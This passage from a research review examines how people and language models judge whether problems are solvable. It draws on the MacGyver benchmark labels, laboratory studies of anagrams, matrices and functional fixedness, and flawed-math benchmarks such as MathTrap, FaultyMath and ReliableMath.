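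If the sample had the same mix as the whole benchmark, 22.4% of its problems would be unsolvable. But participants found accepted solutions to 88.0% of the problems, which leaves at most 12.0% that could be unsolvable. The choice between these values completely changes what the random answers mean:

| If unsolvable problems make up | Share recognised, with the right reason | F grades from unsolvable problems | F grades from solvable problems |
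|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0% of the sample | 83% | at most 2.1 points | at least 16.5 points |
| 22.4% of the sample | 44% | at most 12.5 points | at least 6.1 points |

A benchmark maker would draw opposite lessons from these two cases. In the first, participants recognised most of the unsolvable problems, and nearly all their F grades came from giving up on solvable ones or asking for clarification. In the second, they missed more than half of the unsolvable problems or gave a wrong reason, and up to two-thirds of the F grades may have come from proposing solutions to unsolvable problems.

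Even with the right total, the table would not give a full detection rate, because an answer that correctly says "unsolvable" but gives a bad reason does not earn a C and has no separate grade. A grader could also mark a proposed solution to an impossible problem as "mostly wrong" instead of as wrong about solvability.

In the second case, about 72 problems (22.4% of the sample) would be labelled unsolvable and only about 251 solvable. Graders accepted participants' solutions to about 284 problems, so at least 33 problems with an accepted solution would be labelled unsolvable. Either the label or the grade must be wrong for each of them.

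### Results that contradict each other

The table also gives a higher percentage of correct "unsolvable" answers for the average (12.9%) than for the best answers (10.8%). This should not happen if every problem has one fixed status and equal weight. C is the only correct grade for an unsolvable problem, so if only one participant earns it, that answer is the best one, and the problem counts fully towards the best-answer figure but only partly towards the average. A second set of results in the preprint has slightly different numbers but the same reversal (9.0% for the average and 6.9% for the best), so a typing error is unlikely.

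The results for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, conflict with the human results in a similar way. Graders gave it a C on 16.5% of the problems, although at most 12.0% could be unsolvable given the participants' accepted solutions. If both figures cover the same 323 problems, the graders accepted both a person's solution and Claude 2's explanation that no solution existed on about 15 of them.

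One possible cause is that different graders judged the same problem differently. An answer saying "unsolvable" could then get a C while another participant's solution got an A, and the A would replace the C in the best-answer column. This would explain both contradictions, but it would also mean that the graders did not agree on which problems were solvable. Alternatively, the average may give more weight to problems with more answers, or the rows may cover different sets of problems. Either of these causes would cast much less doubt on the labels.

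Tian and colleagues have released the graded answers, which should make it possible to tell which explanation is right. The paper reports 4,100 graded answers, but the page that accompanies the data reports 4,700. The study tested six models once on each problem and collected as many GPT-4 answers as human ones, so four human answers per problem would give a total of about 4,500, and six would give about 5,800. Both reported totals are closer to the estimate for four.

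The totals are not enough to explain the contradictions over unsolvable problems. Explaining them requires matching each graded answer to its problem's label and looking for problems where graders accepted both a solution and an explanation of why none exists. Without that check, inconsistent grading is only a possible explanation, and the 18.6% is not a reliable estimate of how many *MacGyver* labels are wrong.

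## Laboratory experiments on how people judge solvability

Tian and colleagues recorded what people answered about the *MacGyver* problems, but not how they decided. Psychologists have studied such decisions with simpler puzzles, including anagrams and grids of patterns. They often make some puzzles impossible, so they know whether a person who answers "unsolvable" is right.

Several of these experiments draw on an account that Ackerman and Thompson published in 2017. It separates monitoring, which is judging how well one's own thinking is going, from control, which is deciding what to do next. Ackerman (2026) explains in *It's Time to Opt Out* that people first form an impression of whether a problem is solvable, or whether they could solve it themselves. If the impression is negative, they give up. Otherwise they think of a first solution, then accept it or keep thinking depending on how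 right it feels. They can still give up later. Two people may therefore give the same "unsolvable" label, one after a two-second glance and the other after ten minutes of failed attempts.

### First impressions of matrix puzzles

A Raven's matrix is a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom right one missing. The solver works out the rules behind the rows and columns, then picks the missing figure from eight options. Lauterman and Ackerman (2019), in *Initial judgment of solvability in non-verbal problems*, made unsolvable versions by switching the positions of some figures, which broke the rules. Students saw 30 matrices, half of them unsolvable, without the answer options for up to four seconds each, and judged by gut feeling whether each was solvable. They then attempted all 30 with no time limit and could answer "unsolvable".

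The students tended to call a matrix unsolvable if the original was difficult and solvable if it was easy, whether or not the rules still held. They also spent longer on matrices that they had first judged solvable and were more likely to call them solvable in the end, whether or not they were, so a wrong first impression can apparently persist through a long attempt.

In the first experiment of a follow-up, *Initial judgment of solvability* (2023), the researchers told 30 students that a third of the matrices were solvable and 29 others that two-thirds were. The true share was half, as 36 students from the earlier study already knew. The students took 2.2 seconds on average and did better than chance, but what they had been told affected their judgements more than whether the matrix was solvable. In the regression estimates, the odds of a "solvable" judgement were about 1.4 times as high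 for solvable matrices as for unsolvable ones, and about 1.8 times as high for students told two-thirds as for those told one-third.

The researchers used signal detection theory to separate two things that affect such judgements: how well a person can tell solvable puzzles from unsolvable ones, and how readily the person says "solvable". Let H be the share of solvable puzzles that a person calls solvable, and F the share of unsolvable puzzles that the person wrongly calls solvable. Then

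d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell the puzzles apart, and a lower c means that the person says "solvable" more readily.

Suppose one person has H = 70% and F = 50%, and another has H = 50% and F = 30%. Both have a d′ of 0.52, but c is −0.26 for the first and +0.26 for the second. The first person judges more of the solvable puzzles correctly and the second more of the unsolvable ones, although neither is better at telling the two kinds apart. The false information about the matrices similarly moved c without significantly changing d′.

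Students also favoured matrices whose figures were easy to name, such as rectangles. Such matrices do tend to be easier, but ease of naming could not indicate whether a matrix was solvable, because each broken matrix contained exactly the same figures as the intact one. Ease of naming may not fully explain the preference, since its effect shrank and became uncertain once the analysis accounted for the difficulty of the original matrix. Students may have been responding to other visible signs of an easy puzzle.

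### Anagrams and word triads

Anagrams that are easy to pronounce seem easier to solve but are actually harder. People need more time to unscramble NOGAL (along) than HNWEI (whine), apparently because a pronounceable string is harder to break up. In seven experiments with 536 participants, Topolinski, Bakhtiari and Erle (2016) showed letter strings for between half a second and four seconds. Participants judged the pronounceable strings solvable more often and expected them to take less effort. Experts made the same mistake as novices. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the researchers speculated that people may put less effort into these anagrams because they look easy, which would make them harder still.

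Even so, the participants could to some extent tell real anagrams from strings with no solution, including strings of up to 11 letters shown for only half a second. They may have done this by solving some of the anagrams. *The Penny Drops*, a study of cryptic crosswords, reports that Novick and Sherman distinguished anagram solutions that people find by testing letter combinations from "pop-out" solutions, which often come to mind almost at once. Novick and Sherman also found that surface features such as pronounceability affected weak solvers more than strong ones.

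Burton and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate and Predictive Are Judgments of Solvability?*, let participants answer "already solved" as well as "solvable" and "not solvable", to separate instant solutions from judgements about unsolved anagrams. When the already solved anagrams were excluded, "solvable" judgements were still usually better than chance, but they did not predict whether participants would later solve the anagram or how long they would try. Some groups trained on anagrams that stayed on screen for 16 seconds at first and for half as long in each later block. The training helped them solve more anagrams during the judging phase but did not make their judgements of the unsolved ones more accurate.

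Word triads give similar results. In a coherent triad, such as PINE, CRAB and SAUCE, each word forms a compound or phrase with the same fourth word, in this case APPLE. An incoherent triad has no such fourth word. In 1990 Bowers and colleagues asked people to find the fourth word and to choose which triads were solvable. People could choose reliably even when they did not find the word, according to Macmillan's *Insightful Solutions Are Really Incremental*, a textbook summary. The usual explanation is that reading the three words partly activates the fourth in memory, which produces a faint sense that the three belong together.

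Later experiments have not always found this ability. Ackerman and Beller found in 2017 that students given two seconds per triad could not tell solvable triads from unsolvable ones, whether they were asked about the triad's solvability or their own chances of solving it. In the second experiment of *Initial judgment of solvability*, 90 students judging Hebrew triads did slightly better than chance. They said "solvable" more often when the words were common, although common words made the solvable triads harder, because they have many associations and so give more candidates to search.

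These findings give little reason to trust snap judgements of practical problems. The answer to a triad is a familiar word that the reader's memory already links to the other three. A household repair may require a sequence of actions that the reader has never seen anyone perform, so the reader may have no such link on which to base a quick judgement.

### Giving up after an attempt

*Giving up problem solving* (Payne and Duggan, 2011) reports three experiments in which people had time to attempt water jar problems, where the solver pours water between jars of fixed sizes to reach a target amount. Some targets are impossible. With a tap and jars of four and six litres, for example, nobody can measure out five litres, because every reachable amount is even. In all three experiments, participants worked on unsolvable problems after learning the true probability that a problem was solvable.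 They tried for longer when solvable problems were more common and when there were more distinct arrangements of water to explore. They were also less confident in answering "unsolvable" when they knew that most problems had a solution.

This behaviour makes sense, because a failed attempt is stronger evidence when few problems have solutions. Let p be the share of problems that are solvable, and s the chance that this person would have found a solution by now if one existed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the problem is solvable after a failed attempt is

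p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

If half of the problems are solvable and a person finds four out of five existing solutions (s = 0.8), this comes to 17%. If three-quarters are solvable, which is close to the share in *MacGyver*, it is 37.5%. "Unsolvable" is still the better guess, but it would be wrong three times in eight.

People stop working on a problem before they have ruled everything out. Ackerman proposes that they submit an answer once they are confident enough, and that they accept less confidence the longer they have worked. In this account, they also have a time limit, and they give up if their confidence falls below a level that does not change with time spent.

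Ackerman gave 151 online participants verbal analogies with four options, such as "chick is to hen as calf is to …". Everyone chose an answer and rated their confidence in it, and two of the three groups could then withhold the answer by clicking "I don't know" or "skip". Those two groups withheld 13% and 15% of their answers, so the wording made little difference. Average confidence in the withheld answers was just under 40%, and it was no lower for slow answers than for quick ones. If "unsolvable" ratings work the same way, a benchmark maker who discards the fastest ratings will not necessarily remove the least confident ones.

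A second experiment, with 191 participants, varied the payment. Everyone could earn a bonus of up to 60 pence.

| Payment rule | Answers withheld | Average time per problem | Withheld answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 2p if right, lose 2p if wrong | 12.0% | 13.9 seconds | 48.4% |
| Same rule, with part of the bonus for speed | 11.6% | 11.0 seconds | 37.6% |
| Start with 60p, lose 4p if wrong | 23.1% | 14.9 seconds | 41.4% |

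The speed bonus, which required more than four correct answers per minute, made people work faster without giving up more often. The threat of losses almost doubled the share of answers they withheld. Correct answers earned nothing under that rule, so the surest way to keep the whole 60 pence was to withhold every answer immediately. Only one of the 63 participants did so.

The last column matters most for solvability labels. Withheld answers were correct more often than the 25% expected from random guessing, so people who clicked "I don't know" often had some idea of the answer. They also judged their chances fairly well. Their average confidence in the withheld answers was between 43% and 47%, within about six points of the share that were correct in each group. Every analogy had a correct option, and people could click "I don't know" without claiming that the analogy was impossible. A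 verifier who must choose between "solvable" and "unsolvable" has no such neutral answer, and may call a problem unsolvable because of the same low confidence.

Other people persist too long. *Conditions under which college students cease learning* describes five experiments in which most students kept attempting an unsolvable problem despite making little progress. Even when the researchers asked them to reflect on their confidence in the solution, most used every attempt available.

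Willingness to give up also varies from person to person. *I Choose to Opt-Out of Answering* (Law and colleagues, 2022) found that people who gave up more often on cognitive tests tended to have slightly higher cognitive ability and to make more rational decisions, and were not significantly less confident. The correlations were weak, but they are a reason not to dismiss verifiers as careless only because they often see no solution.

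### Functional fixedness and the candle problem

The candle problem in the *MacGyver* instructions comes from the psychologist Karl Duncker, who gave people the tacks inside a box. Many never thought of emptying the box and pinning it to the wall as a shelf for the candle. They saw it only as a container for tacks, which is the classic example of functional fixedness.

When Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952, people who received the box empty were twice as likely to find the solution as those who received it full of tacks. Both groups had the same objects, so the problem was equally solvable for both. Functional fixedness seems to develop with age. *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (2000) reports that it slowed six- and seven-year-olds on a similar task, while five-year-olds showed no sign of it.

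Small changes in how a problem is written can also affect whether people solve it. Frank and Ramscar (2003) gave Stanford undergraduates a written version of the candle problem, and only 23% solved it. When the researchers underlined phrases such as "box of matches", 55% of another group did. The underlining probably encouraged readers to think of the box as a separate object, without changing the problem itself. People may therefore judge a benchmark problem "unsolvable" more often if it lists "a box of tacks" than if it lists "a box" and "some tacks", although the correct label is the same.

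A person affected by functional fixedness may reason carefully and still misjudge a problem as unsolvable. Someone who sees the box only as a container will consider the tacks, the wax and the matches, correctly reject each idea, and run out of things to try. They then conclude that there is no solution because they believe their search was complete. In the formula above, they overestimate s. Suppose three-quarters of problems are solvable, and a person who has failed to find a solution believes that s was 0.8. They will put the chance that a solution exists at 37.5%. If fixedness had actually reduced s to 0.4, the chance is 64%, and "solvable" would have been the better answer.

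Fixedness may also make people stop earlier. Payne and Duggan's participants gave up sooner when there were fewer arrangements to explore, and overlooking some of an object's uses makes a problem seem to have fewer arrangements than it does. No experiment described here tested the two effects together, so this link is a hypothesis.

People's explanations of their choices do not always reveal the cause. Birch and Rabinowitz (1951) asked participants to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging, and the only heavy objects were an electrical switch and a relay. Participants who had just used the relay in a circuit all chose the switch as the weight, and most of those who had used the switch chose the relay. When asked why, participants said the object they had chosen was obviously better. A verifier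 could likewise give a sincere but wrong explanation that an object is unsuitable.

Being stuck is not a reliable sign of impossibility either. In *Impasse-driven problem solving*, Ross and Arfini (2024) ran four experiments with 856 participants to explain why getting stuck seems necessary for solving a problem by sudden insight, yet also seems to make people much less likely to solve it. A verifier who stops when stuck may be giving up at the stage before an insight.

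### What this predicts for paid crowdworkers

None of these experiments had crowdworkers label problems for a benchmark, so what follows is inference. Ackerman's experiments are the closest because the participants worked online for money, but they answered "I don't know" rather than "unsolvable".

Ackerman's speed bonus did not lead people to call more problems unsolvable, but it rewarded only correct answers. A worker paid a flat fee for each label also earns more by working fast, but gains nothing by being right. That worker is more likely to rely on a first impression, and will probably call a problem solvable if it is easy to read and describes familiar objects. This is a particular risk with text from a language model, which tends to read smoothly whether or not the problem has a solution.

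Asking for written solutions could cause the opposite error, with workers calling solvable problems unsolvable. If a worker can lose pay for a solution that does not work, but nobody can easily disprove the answer "unsolvable", then "unsolvable" is the safe choice. Participants withheld more answers under the threat of losses, which suggests that some workers would choose it. Equal pay for both answers, as in *MacGyver*, removes part of this incentive, but writing a solution still takes more effort than answering "unsolvable".

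Telling workers in the instructions how many problems are unsolvable would probably also shift their labels. If the figure is wrong, workers may not learn this from experience. In *Initial judgment of solvability*, students' readiness to say "solvable" did not change over 30 puzzles without feedback. Benchmark makers who give workers such a figure should therefore publish it with the labels.

False "unsolvable" labels should be most common for problems that need an unusual use of an object. Larger bonuses might not reduce these errors. Zviran's *Introduction of Monetary Incentives Damage Creativity-Related Performance*, a consultancy's summary of a 1962 experiment by Sam Glucksberg, reports that higher rewards made people worse at the candle problem but helped when a task needed no creativity.

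Changing the verifiers' task might help more. McCaffrey (2012) taught people to break each object into parts and describe every part without implying a use, for example by describing a candle's wick as a string and then as a bundle of fibres. The trained group solved 67% more problems of this type than an untrained group. A benchmark maker could ask verifiers to do the same before finalising an answer of "unsolvable", and count how many change their minds.

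## What people do when nobody warns them that a problem is flawed

The *MacGyver* verifiers and participants knew that a problem might have no solution, because "unsolvable" was one of their answer choices. Someone who meets a flawed problem in an exam gets no such hint and has to think of doubting it. Two research teams tested whether people do this by presenting flawed mathematics problems to students as ordinary exercises. The students handled about 84% of the flawed problems correctly in one study and only 21% in the other.

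### The five traps in MathTrap

*Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2024) presents MathTrap, a benchmark made by changing a few words in ordinary problems so that they no longer have a proper answer. Five students with excellent mathematics marks wrote the changes, using five kinds of trap, and checked each other's work.

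| Trap | Share | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined concept | 16% | A triangle has a right angle at X. Find tan X. | The tangent of 90° does not exist. |
| Missing condition | 6% | Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half that number in May. What is the total for April and June? | The problem gives no sales for June. |
| Direct contradiction | 24% | An equilateral triangle has a perimeter of 30 cm and a height of 10 cm. Find its area. | The sides are 10 cm, so the height must be about 8.7 cm. |
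| Indirect contradiction | 38% | Find the integer solution of x² + x = 3. | Both solutions, (−1 ± √13) / 2, are not integers. |
| Violation of common sense | 15% | Max draws five cards from a standard deck. What is the probability that all five are of different suits? | A deck has only four suits. |

These traps should not all get the same label. The clips problem needs clarification, because a sentence about June would make it solvable, while the integer problem is unsolvable. The card problem arguably has an answer, since the probability of drawing five different suits is 0. Zhao and colleagues accept this reasoning in one of the worked examples they wrote for language models, where 0 is an ordinary correct answer to the question of how many prime numbers are divisible by 39. But their grading instructions for trap problems require a response to state the contradiction explicitly. If they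 graded the students by the same rule, a student who wrote only "0" for the card problem would have failed.

### How 43 students did without a warning

Zhao and colleagues recruited 43 science and engineering undergraduates from top universities. Each received one normal problem and one trap problem, chosen at random, without knowing that either might be flawed.

Each student saw only one trap because anyone who finds a trap will look for more. A second trap would have measured how well students search when they are already suspicious, which is a different ability. The normal problem was unrelated to the trap problem, so nobody could find the trap by comparing two versions of the same text.

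The students solved 97.6% of the normal problems and handled 83.8% of the trap problems correctly. Zhao and colleagues then told those who had missed the trap that the problem might contain one, and asked them to try again. This raised the total for trap problems to 95.1%.

These percentages correspond to about 42, 36 and 41 students. None exactly matches a whole number out of 43 (36 out of 43 is 83.7%), so the calculation may omit a few answers, but the discrepancies are tiny.

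The small sample is a bigger limitation. If 36 of 43 students handled the trap correctly, the 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, runs from 70% to 92%. For the normal problems it runs from 88% to over 99%. The intervals overlap, but each student attempted both kinds of problem, so it is better to compare how many got only the normal problem right with how many got only the trap right. About seven students missed the trap and one missed the normal problem. If that one student missed both, the split is six to none. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 3% of the time if the two kinds were equally difficult. If that student got the trap right, the split is seven to one, and the probability is 7%. The traps probably misled some students who could do the mathematics, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

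The results provide very little evidence about the individual kinds of trap. Only 6% of the problems had a missing condition, so two or three students probably saw one. The test set had 155 trap problems and the students attempted at most 43 of them, so most of the labels depend on the judgement of the five students who wrote and checked the problems.

### What the warning changed

About five of the seven students who missed the trap found it after the warning. They evidently had the knowledge they needed but had not thought to use it. With only seven students, though, the 95% interval for the warning's success rate is wide, from 36% to 92%.

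The warning also came with a second attempt. Students who had to answer again could have guessed that their first answer was wrong, and some might have found the trap by rereading the problem. A comparison group that tried again without hearing about traps would have shown how much the warning itself helped.

Nobody received a warning about a normal problem, so the study can't show whether warnings make people reject problems that are sound. In terms of signal detection theory, the warning may have helped students tell flawed problems from sound ones (a higher d′), or only made them less willing to call any problem solvable (a higher c). Either change would raise the score on a set of trap problems, but only a better ability to tell the two apart would improve a benchmark's labels.

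### FaultyMath and its 15 graduate students

The other study produced a much lower figure. In *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers*, Rahman, Ye and colleagues (2024) took 2,000 valid problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and had GPT-4 make each one unsolvable. GPT-4 then tried to solve each altered problem, read an explanation of the flaw and judged whether the flaw was real. The researchers kept the 635 problems whose flaws GPT-4 had missed when solving them but later judged to be real.

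Two people independently reviewed all 635 problems that had passed GPT-4's own check. They confirmed that 363 were unsolvable, and these became the FaultyMath benchmark. They discarded the other 272 as solvable. GPT-4 had therefore wrongly labelled 43% of the problems unsolvable.

One of the confirmed problems is to find two consecutive positive even numbers whose squares differ by 58. If the smaller number is x, then (x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4 = 58, so x = 13.5, which is not a whole number. In another, eight pounds of feathers and two ounces of gold cost $932 together, as do fourteen pounds of feathers and three ounces of gold, and the solver must find the cost of five pounds of feathers and five ounces of gold. The algebra gives $5,825, which was GPT-4 Turbo's answer, but only if feathers cost minus $233 a pound. A solver who calculates the total directly may never notice the negative price.

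Rahman and colleagues gave ten of the flawed problems to each of 15 graduate-level students. The students had 72 hours, could not use AI tools and received no hint that anything was wrong. The reviewers who had graded GPT-4 Turbo's answers also graded the students' answers, and counted a flaw as recognised if the student's written solution showed that they were aware of it. The students recognised the flaw in 32 of 150 attempts (21.33%).

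Rahman and colleagues note that this is slightly better than the 19.72% average of the ten language models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier. The difference is much too small to show that people were better. The 95% interval for the students would run from 16% to 29% even if all 150 answers were independent, which they aren't, because each student gave ten. Three students who realised that every problem was flawed could have supplied 30 of the 32 correct answers. The average alone doesn't show whether this happened or whether most students found two flaws each.

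### Why the two results are so far apart

| | MathTrap | FaultyMath |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43 science and engineering undergraduates | 15 graduate-level students |
| Problems per person | 1 normal, 1 flawed | 10 flawed |
| Who wrote the flaws | Students | GPT-4 |
| Difficulty filter | GPT-3.5 failed at least one of five attempts | GPT-4 missed the flaw |
| Flawed problems handled correctly | 83.8% | 21.3% |

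The participants are one possible reason. For MathTrap, Zhao and colleagues chose students who were likely to be good at mathematics, and the students' results on normal problems show that they could do this sort of mathematics. FaultyMath does not give its students' subjects. It also had no normal problems, so a student who missed a flaw may have been unable to solve even the original problem. Some may also have put little effort into ten hard exercises done in their own time.

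The problems probably differed in difficulty too. Most MathTrap problems also came from MATH, but MathTrap's filter was much easier to pass than FaultyMath's, which removed any problem whose flaw GPT-4 noticed by itself. FaultyMath contains many problems from the harder levels of MATH. About a quarter of MathTrap problems have direct contradictions, which a reader can find without a long calculation.

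However, two language models had similar scores on both tests. Claude 3 Opus recognised 27.8% of the flaws in FaultyMath and 19.0% of those in MathTrap, and Llama 3 70B recognised 7.2% and 7.7%. If FaultyMath's flaws were much better hidden, these models should have done much worse on it. The comparison is imperfect because MathTrap's judge required a response to find the same contradiction as the reference answer, while FaultyMath's judge only checked whether it identified the problem as unsolvable. People may also struggle with different flaws than models do. Even so, the similar scores suggest that the students and their working conditions explain a good part of the gap.

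Scoring could also have lowered the FaultyMath figure by missing students who corrected the flaw without saying so. A student who thinks "58 must be a misprint for 60" and answers 30 (14 + 16) has noticed the flaw, but a grader who saw only the number could not tell.

The number of flawed problems can't explain the gap, because having more of them should have made students more likely to notice. As Rahman and colleagues acknowledge, students with ten flawed problems had more chances to notice a pattern than students with one. They also had three days to do it. Neither percentage measures how often people notice flaws in general.

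### How old is the captain?

Research in schools suggests why capable people answer questions that have no answer. The elementary-school team at the IREM de Grenoble, a French institute for research on mathematics teaching, gave 97 pupils aged about seven to nine this problem: a boat carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, so how old is the captain? The team reports in *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980) that 76 of them (78%) worked out an age from the two numbers.

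The team then gave similar problems to more classes and asked "What do you think of this problem?" after each one. This invited doubt without saying anything was wrong. Even so, 127 of 171 pupils in the same age range (74%) took the problems seriously, as did 23 of 118 pupils aged about nine to eleven (19%). Some others gave an age but wrote that the problem was odd.

The pupils had reasons for their answers. One, asked to find a shepherd's age from 125 sheep and 5 dogs, explained that 125 + 5 = 130 and 125 − 5 = 120 were both too big, but 125 ÷ 5 = 25 was reasonable. In a class of 28, nine pupils said they could not work out a captain's age from sheep falling into the water, but then used seven rows of four tables to calculate a teacher's age as 28, which is believable. Another child calculated their own age as 20 from a number of pencils, and when the teacher objected, blamed the teacher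 for not giving the right numbers.

Mathematics educators call this behaviour the suspension of sense making. Carotenuto, Di Martino and Lemmi (2021), in *Students' suspension of sense making in problem solving*, think the name is misleading, because pupils are making sense in a different way. They have learned that a school problem has an answer and that the teacher expects them to find it. Carotenuto and colleagues also cite studies in which this habit grows stronger as pupils gain experience with school problems. The older French pupils did better on the captain problem, but that problem is openly absurd. A habit of ignoring context may do more harm when a problem looks sensible.

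Pupils think more about reality when their answers have consequences. In an experiment that Carotenuto and colleagues describe, 20 eleven- or twelve-year-olds calculated how many 40-seat buses 328 people would need. The answer is nine, but 18 pupils got it wrong, most by mishandling the remainder. A month later, the same pupils telephoned a bus company to order five-seat minivans for 32 children, and 16 ordered the right number. The second task had smaller numbers and an explicit legal ban on extra passengers, so the telephone call may not explain the whole improvement. Both problems were solvable, unlike the flawed ones considered here. Still, students in a study like FaultyMath, much like pupils with a worksheet, face no consequences if their answers make no sense.

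### Nonsensical problems and language models

In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) reviewed 213 studies and found that the most popular sets of word problems rarely require any thought about the real world. They then gave 287 problems to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, five times each. In the prompt, they told the model only that it was solving a mathematical word problem.

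Of these problems, 27 were nonsensical, meaning they had no meaningful answer because information was missing or the context was impossible. The models declined to answer about a third of the time, mostly on problems like the captain's age. GPT-5 also dealt with the flaw in 24% of its answers, for example by stating an assumption. The model o3 answered 29% of the nonsensical problems as if nothing were wrong. Other answers mentioned a flaw but carried on. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote that having −3 peaches was unusual, then continued the calculation.

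The French pupils faced the captain problem or close variants of it, which the models usually handled best, and Strohmaier and colleagues tested no pupils themselves. The gap between o3's 29% and the pupils' 78% therefore doesn't show that the model was more sensible than a child.

Their review also found that nine of 100 problems drawn at random from SVAMP, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, were nonsensical. They had expected all 100 to be ordinary. SVAMP labels every problem with a number as the correct answer, so a model that rightly declined to answer these nine would lose marks.

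People and models can also fail in opposite ways when a problem changes without warning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. The 100 human participants got 80.5% of the altered riddles right but only 50.5% of the genuine ones. Nine models, running without extended reasoning, got 50.7% of the altered riddles and 84.9% of the genuine ones right. These results suggest that a model may miss a small change because it has memorised the original, while people tend to take the words literally. The study did not test whether people recognise unsolvable problems, because the altered riddles all have answers.

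### What newer models do with and without a warning

Models have improved quickly at noticing flaws. In early 2025, *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the models tested recognised more than 15% of simple problems with no solution. By October 2026, three models could reject every flawed problem in a much harder set. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound and an impossible version. In one pair, a load lifts one end of a beam off its support, but in the impossible version a gauge measures that end moving down. Computer calculations, rather than human opinion, determined which versions were labelled impossible.

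The prompt did not mention flaws, although models could report "cannot solve" instead of "solved". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 in 90 combined attempts. In all 12 cases the model pointed out the flaw in its reply, and in 11 it then solved a corrected problem and reported "solved". A benchmark scored only on the final status would count these cases as failures to notice the flaw.

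When Zhao and colleagues told GPT-4 that a problem might be unsolvable, its score on traps rose from 35.5% to 50.3%, and its score on normal problems did not fall. They did not test how a warning affects students on normal problems. Yang and Wang found that a hint can make a model worse at sound problems. They replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" in their prompt and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12, and still solved the sound ones. Opus 4.8 improved from 9 to 30, but the number of sound problems it solved fell from 24 to 19, and it wrongly rejected two. The size of the benefit for Opus 5 is uncertain because it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 problems in earlier runs with the original prompt.

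In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beam designs when it had to provide a full set of results, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 2. Both could calculate the maximum load accurately when asked for it separately. A follow-up experiment comes closest to comparing "solve this" with "is this solvable?". It used a new set of designs and asked only whether the stated load or speed was possible. Both models rejected every impossible design they received, including ones they had accepted when giving full answers, and they rejected no sound ones.

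Students may behave the same way, but neither Zhao and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues asked comparable groups both questions. The 21% in FaultyMath therefore measures how often 15 students pointed out a flaw without being asked to look for one. They might have done far better if asked to check the same problems for flaws.

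## Problems made unsolvable on purpose and checked by people

The flawed problems in MathTrap and FaultyMath were made by altering sound ones, which makes them easier to judge than problems of unknown status. The checker knows the original answer and what changed, and only has to work out whether an answer remains. A *MacGyver* verifier had to decide from scratch whether any solution existed. Several other benchmarks also alter sound problems, with different people or programs making and checking the changes.

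### Altering one problem

*TREECUT* (Ouyang, 2025) gives an example with food prices. A burger costs $14. Two burgers cost $4 more than three scrambled eggs, three burgers cost $12 more than three pies, and a BLT sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs. The solver must find the price of the sandwich. Two burgers cost $28, so three scrambled eggs cost $24 and the sandwich costs $11.

| Change | Result | Label |
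|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentence linking eggs to burgers | The sandwich costs 11 dollars if an egg costs 8, but 14 if an egg costs 9 | Needs clarification |
| Add that an egg costs 9 dollars | The other prices require an egg to cost 8 | Unsolvable, or needs clarification if the reader suspects a misprint |
| Remove the sentence about pies | The sandwich still costs 11 dollars | Solvable |
| Raise the burger's price to 17 dollars | Three eggs cost 30 dollars, so the sandwich costs 17 | Solvable, with a new answer |

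Ouyang makes only the change in the top row. The bottom two rows show why somebody has to check altered problems. Removing the pies or raising the burger's price changes the text, but the problem still has an answer.

Sometimes people must also decide what counts as an answer. Suppose a problem gives a rectangle's perimeter as 20 cm and asks for its largest possible area. The answer is 25 cm², but if the perimeter is removed, the area can grow without limit. Xue and colleagues told their experts to count "positive infinity" as an answer, so this altered problem would still be solvable. If it required a real number as the answer, it would be unsolvable.

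### How ReliableMath's problems were made

Xue and colleagues built the ReliableMath benchmark starting from 313 solvable problems. They took 30 from the AIME (a difficult American competition), 83 from the easier AMC, 100 from MATH and 100 from Minerva (a set of college-level science problems).

GPT-4o picked out one to three necessary conditions in each problem, for a total of 853 conditions. For each condition, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote one version of the problem that omitted it and another that contradicted it, producing 1,706 altered problems.

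The same two models then checked the results. GPT-4o compared each altered problem with the original to make sure only one condition had changed. DeepSeek-R1 judged whether the problem was unsolvable and wrote a short reason. This check removed 331 problems and left 1,375.

Human experts reviewed these problems and accepted 1,102, of which 537 lack a condition and 565 contain a contradiction. They rejected 273, or about 20%, compared with 43% for FaultyMath. They could reject a problem if it still had an answer, if the rewriting had not made the intended change, or if so much was missing that it was no longer a mathematical problem. Xue and colleagues do not report how many problems the experts rejected for each reason, so the models' error rate on solvability alone could be well below 20%.

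The paper's main text says that the experts held at least a master's degree in a scientific or technical field. But its ethics statement says that most had at least a bachelor's degree in computer science or mathematics, and that they came from crowdsourcing platforms.

### What the experts saw first

Each expert saw the original problem, its answer, the altered version, a note of what had changed, and DeepSeek-R1's reason for calling the altered version unsolvable. Under the instructions, experts did not have to solve the problem and could judge from the reason and the original solution.

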